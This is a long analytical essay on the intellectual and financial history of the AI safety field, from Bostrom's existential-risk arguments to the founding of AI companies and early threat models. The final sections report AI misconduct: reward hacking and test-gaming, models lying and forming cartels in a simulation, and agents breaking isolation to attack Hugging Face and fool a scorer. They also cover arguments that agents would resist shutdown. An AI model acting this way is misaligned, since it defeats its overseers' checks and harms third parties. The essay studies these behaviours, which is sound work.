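1. The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes the Milky Way, has about 10¹³ stars.
2. With advanced nanotechnology, a civilisation could get about 10⁴² computer operations a second from each star, or 10⁵⁵ in all.
3. Running a human mind takes about 10¹⁷ operations a second, so the supercluster could support 10⁵⁵ ÷ 10¹⁷ = 10³⁸ minds at once.
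4. If each life lasts a century, a century of delay costs 10³⁸ lives. A century has about 3.2 × 10⁹ seconds, so each second costs roughly 3 × 10²⁸ lives, which Bostrom rounds to 10²⁹.

Because readers may doubt that a simulated mind is a person, he also gave an estimate for biological humans. Ten billion people around each star would total 10²³, and more than ten trillion lives would be lost for each second of delay. He took the figure for computing power from a manuscript on planet-sized computers and the nanotechnology from Drexler.

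Bostrom concluded from this that reducing risk matters more than hurrying, although the argument seems to favour speed. If a settled supercluster would last a billion years, a delay of ten million years would reduce the total by only 1 per cent. Raising the chance of ever settling it by one percentage point gains at least as much. An increase from 50 to 51 per cent would make up for a delay of nearly twenty million years. By the same reasoning, a ten-year delay is worthwhile if it cuts the risk by one part in a hundred million. The number of lives cancels out of this comparison, so it doesn't matter whether the figure is 10²⁹ or ten trillion. The size of the number matters only when comparing existential risk reduction with another cause, such as preventing malaria.

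Bostrom concluded that a utilitarian, who wants as much total wellbeing as possible, should make reducing existential risk "priority number one, two, three and four".

### What the result depends on

This conclusion depends on several ethical premises. The premises are that future lives will be worth living, that their value keeps adding up however many there are, that a life in the distant future counts as much as one today, and that failing to create a happy person is a loss. The argument also relies on expected value, so a small chance of an enormous good can outweigh a smaller good that is certain.

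Bostrom thought the conclusion could hold even with some discounting of the future, but discounting at a constant rate weakens it greatly. At 1 per cent a year, cutting risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of only one or two years, instead of ten million. Many philosophers, however, reject discounting a life merely because it comes later.

Others hold that morality concerns only people who exist or will exist anyway, and that nobody is worse off for never having been born. Bostrom considered this view. Under it, the loss from sudden extinction would have been about 40 years of life for each of the six billion people then alive. He called that a very large disaster, but in the same range as poverty, hunger and disease, so preventing it would not automatically take priority over everything else.

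He then added the transhumanist point that if there is even a 1 per cent chance that some people alive today will live long enough to enjoy a settled universe, they have an enormous stake in reaching it. They also have a reason to hurry, because anyone who dies of old age first will miss it. A transhumanist who cares only about existing people may therefore end up closer to Andreessen's position than to Bostrom's.

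Extinction is worth worrying about even without the astronomical numbers. A 1 per cent chance of killing the eight billion people now alive is an expected loss of 80 million lives, which would justify a great deal of spending by a government that cared only about the living. Bostrom's premises can make even a tiny reduction in a tiny risk the top priority, whereas without them the case depends much more on how likely the disaster is and whether anyone can prevent it.

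### Three waves of existential risk studies

Beard and Torres (2024) divide the study of existential risk into three waves in *Ripples on the Great Sea of Life*, which takes its title from Bostrom's remark. The first wave, in the early 2000s, was openly transhumanist and techno-utopian. The second grew with effective altruism after 2009 and adopted longtermism, aiming to create as much value as possible over the whole future. The third, in recent years, has brought in disaster studies, environmental science and public policy. Its researchers are less interested in ethics and more interested in how global systems fail, for instance when a harvest failure and a debt crisis hit the same weak governments.

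Effective altruism allowed people to accept Bostrom's priorities without sharing his transhumanist hopes. Someone who had no wish to live for a thousand years could still agree that future people matter and that there may be very many of them. The meaning of "astronomical waste" also changed. In Bostrom's title, it referred to the loss from settling space late. According to the EA Forum entry *Astronomical waste*, writers who use the phrase to support longtermism usually mean the loss from never settling space, or from settling it badly.

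The division into waves is a convenient simplification. Beard and Torres acknowledge that many researchers moved between waves without feeling that they had changed their minds, and that the newer waves did not replace the older ones. Torres is one of the two critics who coined the term TESCREAL, so the emphasis on transhumanism is unsurprising, but Bostrom's own texts support the description of the first wave. *Democratising Risk*, by Cremer and Kemp, also calls the techno-utopian approach the original one and still by far the most influential.

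### How the posthuman content disappeared

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Someone who finds human enhancement repellent could sign it, because it mentions neither posthumans nor lost potential. The permanent ban of 2100 would not be a problem by the statement's standard, and might even count as a success.

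AI companies moved still further from Bostrom's definition when they wrote rules for their own models. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, gave thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage as examples of the catastrophes it was meant to prevent. OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework used nearly the same figures to define severe harm. An engineered germ that killed 5,000 people would meet both companies' thresholds but fall far short of Bostrom's. The companies probably set lower thresholds because they can at least estimate whether a model would help someone kill thousands of people, but have no test for the loss of humanity's potential.

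Some influential people in the field kept the older view. In 2018 Nate Soares, who ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (formerly the Singularity Institute), wrote that never building artificial general intelligence would be a tragedy comparable to being wiped out by it. In 2025 he and Yudkowsky published a book calling for a worldwide halt to the development of superintelligence. These positions are compatible because, on Bostrom's premises, even a very long delay would lose almost none of the future's potential value, while a permanent ban would lose nearly all of it.

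### Was safety a rebranding?

In *Effective Altruism*, Gleiberman (2023) quotes Soares's remark as evidence that the field's concern with safety serves another purpose, and calls effective altruism "a Trojan horse for transhumanism". On this account, the Extropians' optimism had become embarrassing by the late 1990s, so other transhumanists presented the same programme of superintelligence, enhancement and space settlement as a way to protect humanity from dangerous technology. Gleiberman compares this to inoculation, in which a movement admits a weakness early to limit the damage critics can do with it later.

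The main supporting document is a 2002 strategy text by James Hughes, a sociologist and an officer of the World Transhumanist Association. Hughes advised transhumanists to give up their "elitist anarcho-capitalist roots" and support government action to make the new technologies safe and fairly distributed. He thought this would win them public support.

Gleiberman also points out that advocates of safety work often treat superintelligence as inevitable, yet some of them warn that failing to build it would be a catastrophe. Nobody would need that warning if superintelligence really were inevitable. Bostrom can answer that he thought technological arrest was possible but improbable. Even so, Gleiberman is right that talk of inevitability discourages people from asking whether anyone should build superintelligence.

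Hughes's colleagues already had this concern when he recommended it, so it probably did not originate as rebranding. Good warned in 1959 that intelligent machines might exterminate humanity, and Wiener published his warning in 1960, when there was no organised transhumanist movement to rebrand. Drexler described the dangers of nanotechnology in 1986. Yudkowsky accepted in 1998 that a superintelligence might kill everyone. The World Transhumanist Association's 1999 list of frequently asked questions, which Bell and Taillandier cite, argued that trial and error would not work for technologies able to destroy the species. Bostrom presented an early version of his paper at the Foresight gathering in April 2001.

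Bostrom also did little to hide his transhumanism. The abstract of his 2002 paper refers to the transition to a "posthuman" society, and in the paper he recommends superintelligence while also warning about it. Gleiberman quotes the Singularity Institute telling donors in 2002 that the singularity was the most effective way to do good with their money. The institute would have had little reason to advertise this if safety were a cover story.

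A weaker version of the claim is more convincing, namely that Bostrom and his colleagues wanted academic respectability and their sincere concern with safety helped them get it. Gleiberman's evidence is also stronger for effective altruism than for the earlier movement, since many newcomers to effective altruism met the movement's arguments about malaria nets well before its arguments about settling the galaxy. That order alone is not enough to show whether this was a deliberate strategy or simply a matter of starting with the easier case.

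### The four tests applied

The concept of existential risk clearly had ties to transhumanism, because Nick Bostrom, who defined the term, had also co-founded the World Transhumanist Association. He published the paper defining it in the association's journal and thanked Hanson, Freitas and Gubrud for their comments.

Bostrom's classification of existential risks borrows directly from transhumanism. Most of it depends on the term "posthumanity", and he referred readers to the *Transhumanist FAQ*, which he had largely written himself, for the term's meaning.

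The definition has lasted better than the ideas behind it. Its phrase about humanity's potential still appears in general descriptions of AI safety, but companies and governments have mostly replaced it with references to extinction or a number of deaths. Longtermists have kept more of the original meaning.

Concern about human extinction would very probably have arisen without transhumanism. Beard and Torres describe how scientists who had worked on the atomic bomb founded a magazine in 1945 to warn the public, and how Bertrand Russell and Albert Einstein warned in 1955 that a war with hydrogen bombs might end the human race. Philosophers did not need transhumanism to value the distant future either. J. J. C. Smart argued in 1973 that giving future generations less weight was parochial. Bostrom's paper relies heavily on a 1996 book about extinction by the philosopher John Leslie.

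The crunch category classes a peaceful, healthy but permanently human world with the end of the world, which nuclear scientists and environmentalists would hardly have done. That judgement came from transhumanism, and it still affects policy, because people who accept it can support a long pause in AI development but have a strong reason to oppose a permanent one.

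## Forums, donors and the founding of AI companies

When Bostrom defined existential risk in 2002, almost nobody earned a living by studying the dangers of superintelligence. By 2025 about 1,100 people worked full time on AI safety, up from about 400 in 2022. Roughly 600 of the 1,100 did technical research, and 500 worked in policy, advocacy and similar jobs. These totals come from staff pages and educated guesses, so they are rough and may miss many people inside the big AI companies. A few wealthy donors paid for much of the growth, and some of them also invested in the companies whose products people in the field worry about.

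### From a mailing list to a payroll

Brian and Sabine Atkins paid to launch the Singularity Institute in 2000. In 2005 it moved to Silicon Valley, where Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal, became its best-known donor and eventually gave it more than $1 million. He also helped pay for the first Singularity Summit, which the institute organised with Stanford University in 2006. The *San Francisco Chronicle* called the event a "coming-out party" for transhumanism. The summits brought people from the old mailing lists together with investors and scientists, but the institute stayed small, and in 2011 it still worked from four apartments in Berkeley. It sold its name and the summits in December 2012 and became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) a month later.

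Jaan Tallinn, one of the programmers who built Skype, read Yudkowsky's essays in 2009 and had given the institute more than $600,000 by 2019. He also helped found the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge and the Future of Life Institute in Boston.

Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute was part of Oxford University. In 2005 the technology writer James Martin gave Oxford over £70 million, and according to Asterisk's *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*, a small part of it paid for a few researchers for three years. Bostrom looked for clever people willing to work on questions that had no settled method. Oxford's philosophy faculty stopped the institute from hiring and raising money in 2020, and the institute closed in April 2024.

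Neither institute could have recruited a thousand people. LessWrong, which grew out of a blog that Yudkowsky shared with Hanson, supplied readers from 2009, and effective altruism gave people a reason to change jobs. Quillette's *How Effective Altruism Lost Its Way* (2023) recounts how the movement's founders in Oxford started Giving What We Can in 2009 to encourage donations to effective charities and, two years later, 80,000 Hours to advise people on careers. According to 80,000 Hours' *AI safety fieldbuilding*, people now enter the field through career advice, university groups, conferences, shared offices and grants. Training fellowships take them further. Stanford students started the largest, MATS, which pairs beginners with experienced researchers. Applications to MATS have risen about twentyfold in three years, and Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* reports that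 it is now almost as hard to get into as Harvard.

Most of the money for this came from Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, through Open Philanthropy (renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025). The table includes investments as well as gifts because the same group of people made both.

| Year | From | To | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2006 | Thiel | Singularity Institute | $100,000 in matching funds |
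| 2017 | Open Philanthropy | OpenAI | $30 million over three years |
| 2019 | Open Philanthropy | MIRI | About $2.1 million over two years |
| 2020 | Open Philanthropy | MIRI | $7.7 million over two years |
| 2021 | Tallinn and other investors | Anthropic | $124 million (investment) |
| 2022 | FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange | Anthropic | About $500 million (investment) |

Manifund, a charitable funding website, counts 189 grants worth $324.3 million from Coefficient Giving's main AI fund in 2025, and 75 worth $240.6 million so far in 2026. Coefficient Giving's public database is incomplete and omits, for example, a $160 million grant to an organisation called Resolution that the foundation announced in July 2026. The foundation puts its 2025 commitments to technical safety, security and fieldbuilding at $351 million.

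### How the field reproduces itself

*Field-building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety* (2024), by Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues at Princeton, examines how these institutions fit together. In Overthink's *AI Safety with Shazeda Ahmed*, Ahmed explains that the team began in 2022 by looking at the grants of the FTX Future Fund, the charity of the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried, to find out who worked on AI safety. They concluded that several overlapping groups had merged into one "epistemic community", whose members share values and ways of producing knowledge.

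The study looks at four places where this happens. Career advisers and members of web forums recruit people and tell them which problems matter. Forecasters estimate when advanced AI will arrive and how likely it is to cause a disaster. Researchers write papers, many of which others in the community build on before peer review. Donors offer prizes for work on questions they choose. In 2022, for instance, the FTX Future Fund offered up to $1.5 million to anyone who could greatly change its estimates about AI. Entrants could disagree with the fund, but they had to express their disagreement as a better probability estimate.

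Ahmed and her colleagues argue that these activities reinforce one another. A student who reads a forecast of superintelligence within ten years has a reason to change careers, and may later write a paper that later forecasters cite. Members take jobs in companies, universities and government, and bring the ideas with them. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) uses the study to warn that the community's heavy reliance on trust and reputation puts it at risk of monoculture.

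The study began with the grants of an effective altruist charity, so it was bound to find many effective altruists and cannot measure how much of AI safety belongs to this community. It also largely left out parallel groups such as AI ethics. Physicists and economists have their own jargon, close friendships and favourite funders too, so without a comparison it is hard to tell whether AI safety is unusually closed. Public posts and competitions are weak evidence of why people joined or what they think in private. Ahmed has since begun interviewing members, and UC Santa Cruz (2025) announced a talk on the first results.

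A study of how a belief spreads also cannot settle whether the belief is true. Ahmed is openly critical of the field. In UCLA DataX's *7 Questions With Shazeda Ahmed*, she estimates that about a fifth of the people on *Time* magazine's recent lists of influential people in AI come from AI safety, and she regards this as a distortion. That share is a distortion only if the field deserves less attention, which the two sides dispute.

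A 2023 survey by Open Philanthropy gives more direct evidence of what brings people into the field. The foundation asked 329 people who worked on global catastrophic risks, or were likely to, for the four most important influences on their careers. University groups came first, with 25 per cent, followed by 80,000 Hours with 20. Yudkowsky's writing had 11 per cent and Bostrom's 4. *The case for AI safety capacity building work*, by a member of the foundation's staff, publishes these results to encourage people to recruit and train others for the field, work to which the author's team gave over $150 million in 2025. The foundation was evaluating its own grants and chose whom to ask, so it probably heard too little from people who had arrived by other routes.

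Still, the figures suggest that by 2023 most newcomers met the founders' ideas through an organisation, and they could do so without ever having heard of the Extropians. Marius Hobbhahn, one of the people whose careers the post describes, was handed a copy of *Superintelligence* in his first week as a student in 2015. He later took part in MATS and then founded Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception.

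### Three companies

The AI safety circle had personal and financial links to DeepMind. Shane Legg, who founded the company in London in 2010 with Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman, had won a $10,000 prize from the Singularity Institute's Canadian branch for his doctoral research on machine intelligence. Legg and Hassabis went to the 2010 Singularity Summit hoping to find an investor, and Yudkowsky introduced them to Thiel, who invested in the company, as did Tallinn. A year later Legg told a LessWrong member that AI was "my number 1 risk for this century". But DeepMind's ambition also had other sources. Hassabis, a neuroscientist and former game designer, mainly wanted to understand intelligence and use it for science.

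Google bought DeepMind in 2014, and fear of Google then helped to produce OpenAI. In February 2015 Sam Altman, who ran a start-up programme, wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, and recommended Bostrom's book. That May he emailed Elon Musk that stopping AI was almost certainly impossible, so it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". OpenAI opened in December as a non-profit with $1 billion in pledges and Thiel among its backers. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* also traces Altman's decision to start OpenAI back to AI doom literature.

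Open Philanthropy's 2017 grant also secured its head, Holden Karnofsky, a seat on OpenAI's board. The foundation disclosed that he shared a house with two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, and was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela.

In 2021 the Amodeis and five other former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026), which draws on interviews with former staff, reports that the founders did so because they thought OpenAI's leaders did not take safety seriously enough and could not be trusted with such a powerful technology. Some interviewees also mentioned personal conflicts between Altman and Dario Amodei. Most of Anthropic's early employees came from the AI safety community, and many were effective altruists.

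People still move from donor organizations to AI companies. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith explains that he was leaving the foundation after almost seven years, much of it spent on research into AI risk, to help design the character of Anthropic's AI model Claude. Émile Torres calls Anthropic "basically an EA organization" in *Anthropic's IPO and Why You Don't Hate Effective Altruism Enough* (2026). That description fits the company's first years reasonably well, but it fits much less well now that Anthropic has more than 5,000 employees.

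### Whether fear of the race helped to start it

In a 2022 *Wired* essay, *Effective Altruism Is Pushing a Dangerous Brand of AI Safety*, Timnit Gebru accused effective altruists of creating a race to build harmful systems in the name of safety. Altman made a similar claim in 2023, when he wrote that Yudkowsky had done more than anyone to speed up artificial general intelligence. He said Yudkowsky had interested many people in it, helped DeepMind get funding and played a critical part in the decision to start OpenAI. Altman may have enjoyed teasing Yudkowsky, who wanted OpenAI to stop, but he was there, and his account agrees with his emails and with the story of the summit.

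*Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) summarises interviews in which safety researchers were asked what the AI safety movement had got wrong. Some named its support for the leading AI companies and the race that followed. None of the interviewees worked at MIRI, whose staff would probably have criticised this support more strongly.

Safety research also made the products better. In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, including Christiano, Amodei and Legg, published a method for training an AI system by asking people which of two behaviours they preferred. They intended it to address Wiener's problem of giving machines goals that nobody could write down. OpenAI later used a version of it to turn a language model that only continued text into ChatGPT, an assistant that followed instructions.

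The companies' defenders can answer that all this would have happened anyway. In 2012 a neural network from the University of Toronto won an image-recognition contest by a wide margin, and Google, Facebook and the Chinese company Baidu were soon hiring people who could build such networks. Google's researchers were trying to improve translation when they introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017. Faster chips and the hope of profit did not depend on Bostrom's work. If powerful AI was coming regardless, it was arguably better for people who worried about it to help build it.

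This is a good argument about whether such AI would arrive, but a weaker one about when. Google had a capable chatbot in 2022 but did not release it to the public until after ChatGPT appeared, and then did so within four months. OpenAI had also bet on making language models much larger when few other laboratories would spend the money, and several of the researchers behind that bet later founded Anthropic. A company that did not expect machines to surpass people soon would have had less reason to make that bet.

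The belief that somebody else will build powerful AI is partly self-fulfilling. Altman started OpenAI in response to Google, and Anthropic's founders started their company in response to OpenAI. Drexler had made the same argument about nanotechnology, but nobody could build an assembler, so it led to an institute and some guidelines, while in AI it led to competing companies. The AI founders also had a motive to hold this belief, since it let them do the most exciting work in their field with a clear conscience.

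The AI race would probably have happened without the safety movement, because large companies already had the researchers, the computers and the motive. But the movement very probably helped determine who led the race and made it start sooner, perhaps by a few years. It is much harder to say whether the world is safer with these leaders, since nobody can observe the race Google would have run without them.

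### The quarrel over Anthropic

Anthropic went public on 19 November 2026. In its prospectus, it warned investors that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Bostrom had introduced the term "existential risk" in a transhumanist journal 24 years earlier. According to Nolan, the company was worth about $1.76 trillion at the end of the first day, but its value later fell towards $1 trillion. More than 100 people protested outside its headquarters, including Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had resigned in September over safety.

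A day earlier the Center for AI Safety had released a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". Its signatories complained that Anthropic warned against AI that improves itself while racing to build it first. The organisers also pointed out that in February the company had dropped its promise to pause on its own if necessary. The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (November 2026) notes that the signatories ranged from safety researchers to accelerationists, who presumably had different aims. The Center for AI Safety has itself taken millions of dollars from Open Philanthropy, and its director, Dan Hendrycks, has advised Musk's company xAI, a competitor of Anthropic.

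Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, told Nolan that many researchers he knew thought Anthropic "the most likely company to get everyone killed". Anthropic replied that it wants a "race to the top", in which a careful company succeeds commercially and its rivals have to compete on safety. For that to work, the rivals must copy its precautions more than its pace. Anthropic weakened its case when it gave up its promise to pause alone, because this showed that competition can also loosen the precautions of the company meant to set the example.

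Connor Williams (2026) extended the complaint from the company to the movement around it. *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It*, published on the day of the share sale, argues that effective altruists have grown too close to AI companies and too willing to hand the future to AI, and that humanists should take the lead. Potential donations illustrate the financial part of this charge. Compact's *Misanthropic Altruism* puts the total that six grantmakers close to effective altruism gave in 2025 at $1.25 billion. If Anthropic were worth $1 trillion and its shareholders gave away 1 per cent of it, they would give $10 billion, eight times as much. Some of that might well go to organisations that evaluate AI companies, including Anthropic. Even honest staff at those organisations could feel awkward about publishing a report that hurt the share price.

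The other half of Williams's charge concerns AI safety's transhumanist inheritance. Bostrom counted a good posthuman future as success, and in 1998 Yudkowsky contemplated humanity's replacement calmly. But many people in AI safety reject that outcome, and Yudkowsky now campaigns to stop the AI companies.

The public break with Anthropic is some evidence against Williams, since people who shared old friends and funders with the company were willing to attack it just before its greatest success. But Cremer and Kemp, whose *Democratising Risk* challenged the techno-utopian approach to existential risk, wrote that they lost friends, collaborators and mentors in arguments over whether to publish it, including some about whether effective altruist donors would stop funding them. *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the Trump administration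 also attacks effective altruism, but for promoting AI "doom".

### What insularity gained and cost

In its early years the field had little choice but to keep to itself. The AI professor David Krueger told Transformer that most academics dismissed it as "very fringe". Ordinary departments and journals would probably have rejected a young researcher's work on superintelligence. Having its own forums and donors let the field work for a decade on a problem that almost nobody else took seriously. It could also work quickly. Hobbhahn complains that even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, which feels to him like three years at the current pace of AI.

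The same arrangements let weak ideas survive. Krueger asked safety researchers outside universities why they did not publish in the usual places. They said they already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to, did not know how to write such papers and were too busy. Specialists in language processing complain that newcomers to interpretability, the study of the computations inside AI models, keep rediscovering methods published years ago. Transformer's main funder is Coefficient Giving, so this criticism comes from within the community it describes.

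Rao (2026), who has been on friendly terms with the rationalists for nearly twenty years, makes a deeper objection in *EA Safety*. He finds them good at expressing doubt within a model, for example by lowering a probability from 80 to 60 per cent, but much worse at doubting the model itself. Forecasts and prizes reward the first skill, but an objection from another discipline, or from someone like the welfare-rights organiser, may not be about a probability.

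The AI safety field is becoming less closed, mostly because outsiders are joining. Accepted papers on AI safety at the three main machine-learning conferences rose from 9 in 2019 to 999 in 2026, with one of that year's conferences still to come. These counts are approximate because a language model classified the papers from their titles and abstracts. Five of the nine papers in 2019 had a link to a known safety organisation or donor, compared with only 150 of the 954 that could be checked in 2026, although the count misses some links. Safety researchers still seldom work with people in AI ethics. Charitable funding remains extremely concentrated. Over the whole period, authors thanked Open Philanthropy in 120 papers and the next most often thanked fund in 10.

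## Assumptions about the machine, compared with the systems built

Newcomers who learned about AI risk from LessWrong or *Superintelligence* mostly read about the same imaginary machine. Bostrom's best-known thought experiment describes an AI whose goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. It becomes far more intelligent than people, takes control of the world's resources and turns everything, including people, into paperclips. The story assumes that the dangerous AI is one unified agent, that it maximises a fixed goal, that intelligence is a single quantity that can rise suddenly, and that a machine will lack human values unless somebody writes them in. People in the older traditions passed these assumptions on before anyone had a system to check them against.

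### A goal that never changes

The assumption that the machine has a fixed goal came mainly from cybernetics. In Wiener's example, a bottle factory keeps making bottles until its owner is bankrupt. Economists supplied the mathematics of an agent that ranks every outcome and picks the best one available. Assuming a fixed goal drew attention to how a harmless-sounding purpose can do great harm. It also made it natural to ask what almost any machine with a fixed goal would do, whatever that goal was.

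The usual answer is instrumental convergence, the thesis that most goals give an agent reason to seek resources and avoid shutdown. The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro made a similar argument in 2008, and Bostrom gave the thesis its standard form in 2012. *Institutional AI* (2026) uses the example of an agent whose only goal is to calculate the digits of pi. It would have reason to acquire more computers, which would let it calculate more digits, and to avoid being switched off, which would end the calculation. It would also have reason to protect its goal, because it would stop calculating if the goal changed. Samuel had noticed that a machine's purpose produces subsidiary intentions, but not that very different purposes might produce the same ones.

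In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) accepts that power is useful for many goals but denies that much follows from this. Bostrom infers what agents are likely to do from what would help them. The argument for catastrophe requires the much stronger claim that agents would pursue power far enough to permanently disempower humanity. Money would help Thorstad achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law.

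Some researchers have tried to prove the thesis mathematically. The best-known theorem, by the AI researcher Alexander Turner and four colleagues (2021), relies on counting. In a much simplified version, a machine can end up shut down or in one of three other states, which it can reach only by staying on. There are 24 ways to assign the values 1, 2, 3 and 4 to these four states. Shutdown gets the highest value in only 6 of them, so in the other 18 the machine does best by staying on.

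Thorstad replies with a thought experiment in which engineers replace the shutdown state with nine harmless states, together called Dreamland, where the machine counts sheep and from which it can never return. Dreamland now makes up nine of the twelve possible end states, so by the same counting the machine goes there three times out of four. If the counting is sound, engineers have an easy way to neutralise a dangerous machine. If a clever machine would see that the nine states are much the same as shutdown, then counting states is a poor guide to its behaviour. Thorstad adds that a man who helps an old lady across the street isn't lucky to have good values merely because we can list many crimes he might have preferred. His values depend on how he acquired them, just as a machine's depend on its training.

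This is a good objection to anyone who treats the theorem as a forecast. *The Veto Variable* (2026) defends a version of instrumental convergence but concedes that it establishes only an incentive, not a prediction, while the strength of that incentive is unknown. But the bank example is reassuring only if the machine has scruples like Thorstad's. Imperfect training might give it only some of them, or scruples that it drops in situations its trainers did not foresee. Researchers can investigate this through experiments, but not by counting.

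### The worries restated for machine learning

The question of whether a superintelligence would seize power was too broad to test in experiments. In 2016, six researchers from Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley, including Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, proposed narrower questions in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. They wrote about accidents, meaning harm that a system's designers did not intend, and used a cleaning robot as an example.

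| Problem | What could go wrong with the robot |
|---|---|
| Negative side effects | It knocks over a vase because that is the quickest way across the room |
| Reward hacking | It earns its reward for seeing no mess by covering the mess up |
| Scalable oversight | Its owner cannot check every decision, so it throws away a phone with the sweet wrappers |
| Safe exploration | It tries out new ways of mopping and puts a wet mop in an electrical socket |
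| Distributional shift | It learned to clean offices and uses the same methods in a factory, where they are dangerous |

Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, connect side effects to Bostrom's paperclips, reward hacking to Yudkowsky's deceptive machines, and oversight to the supervision of a superintelligence. These links are plausible, but the last two problems in the table were already ordinary topics in machine learning. Restating these worries let people work on them without believing in superintelligence. It also kept the older picture of one machine with one reward.

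Reward hacking has become the best-supported of the old warnings. In a simple simulation that Thorstad describes, an agent had to minimise the number of dry tomato plants it could see, so it put a bucket over its head and stopped watering. More capable systems do worse things. In 2025 Anthropic researchers reported that models that had learned to game their grading on programming tasks went on to misbehave in unrelated ways. Golechha, Black and Bloom at the UK AI Security Institute found some of the same effect in a follow-up study, *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*.

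Models have also deceived others and exceeded their authority in tests. *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (Anderson, 2026) describes a simulated business competition in which Anthropic's model Claude lied, formed illegal cartels and refused to pay refunds. During a security test, another Anthropic model pressed the maintainer of a real software project to accept harmful code.

Wiener and Good would have recognised most of this, but it fits less well with the assumption that a machine's goal never changes. Anderson contrasts the classic threat, an agent that covertly pursues one aim in every setting, with goals that models seem to adopt only in some settings, such as getting a high score above all else. People who expect a fixed goal will look for a hidden aim, and may not ask why a model that behaves well in a thousand conversations cheats when given an impossible test.

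### One agent or a crowd

Good wrote about "the first ultraintelligent machine", Yudkowsky planned a single Sysop, and Bostrom discussed a singleton, a world order with one decision-making agency at the top. Mainstream AI textbooks described their subject as the design of intelligent agents. Thinking about a single agent led researchers to ask what goals it might have and whether it could deceive its overseers, but they paid less attention to what machines might do to one another.

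Drexler made the main early case against this picture in *Reframing Superintelligence*, a 2019 report for Bostrom's institute. He expected AI to arrive as a large collection of services, each doing a bounded task and then stopping. A hospital might use one service to read scans, another to plan rotas and a third to propose drugs. Other services would help develop new ones, so AI could speed up its own development without any one system redesigning itself. People could then have the benefits of superintelligence without building an agent that might act against them.

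Sceptics correctly answered that customers would want systems that act on their own. Companies now sell general models that do thousands of different jobs, and agents, which are copies of a model that work through a task with little supervision. Drexler was right that most of these agents do a limited job and then stop, but this did not prevent the most alarming incident so far.

In July 2026 OpenAI set tens of thousands of agents to work on a cybersecurity test, meaning each to work on its own problem in isolation. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of these helped break into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Many had problems that were, by accident, impossible to solve. They seem to have attacked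 mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, so they could trick it into passing them.

Cotra (2026), one of the investigators, writes in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* of expecting to find a few agents that had escaped separately, but finding large teams whose members risked failing their own tasks to get information for the others. Some volunteers ended their runs early. Instrumental convergence would lead one to expect agents to seek information, access and allies, but these agents gave up their own runs surprisingly easily. The agents had no single commander. METR estimates that the chief coordinator sent about a tenth of all assignments while it was active, and agents often passed parts of their work on to others. *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior reasoning*, a LessWrong page on the report, quotes the reasoning of one agent that judged the activity malicious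 and refused to take part.

Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI on the inquiry and had to leave much of the reading of some 1,300 very long transcripts to AI agents, which were often unreliable. Anderson notes that OpenAI had switched off its monitoring for the test and used models that refused fewer dangerous requests, so the incident is weak evidence of how often ordinary products would do this. Another investigator, Greenblatt (2026), adds in a summary, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, that the agents were trying to fool the scorer and only rarely seemed to be trying to deceive people.

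Controlled experiments give a better idea of how a group affects its members' behaviour. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 of them with 20,111 agents. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test, which correct code would fail. The instructions forbade tricks to pass the tests and told agents to stop and explain if they could not finish. Of the agents working alone, 7 per cent cheated. In other experiments, agents worked in teams and could read their teammates' earlier submissions. Among those that saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, 94 per cent cheated too, compared with 4 per cent of those that saw only honest work.

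Catching cheats only partly prevented further cheating. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them cheated. Vaid also built networks of 256 agents in which each agent saw unlabelled work from six neighbours. There, 44 per cent of the agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the rest. Warnings from honest agents worked much better before the system had accepted a cheat. After the same warning, 20 per cent of agents copied an unlabelled cheat and 82 per cent copied an accepted one.

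The group was not the only cause of cheating, since 30 of 68 lone agents cheated when Vaid told them that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests. The effect of a bad example could fade. Within the same conversation, 70 per cent of agents that had seen one cheated on a new problem, compared with 32 per cent of those that had not. But when a fresh agent took over with only written notes, the figure was 39 per cent, and when the networks of 256 agents moved on to a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule. A machine with the fixed goal of passing tests would have gone on cheating. Most of the experiments used a single OpenAI model. Vaid also planted the first cheat in most of them, so they are better evidence of how cheating spreads than of how often it starts.

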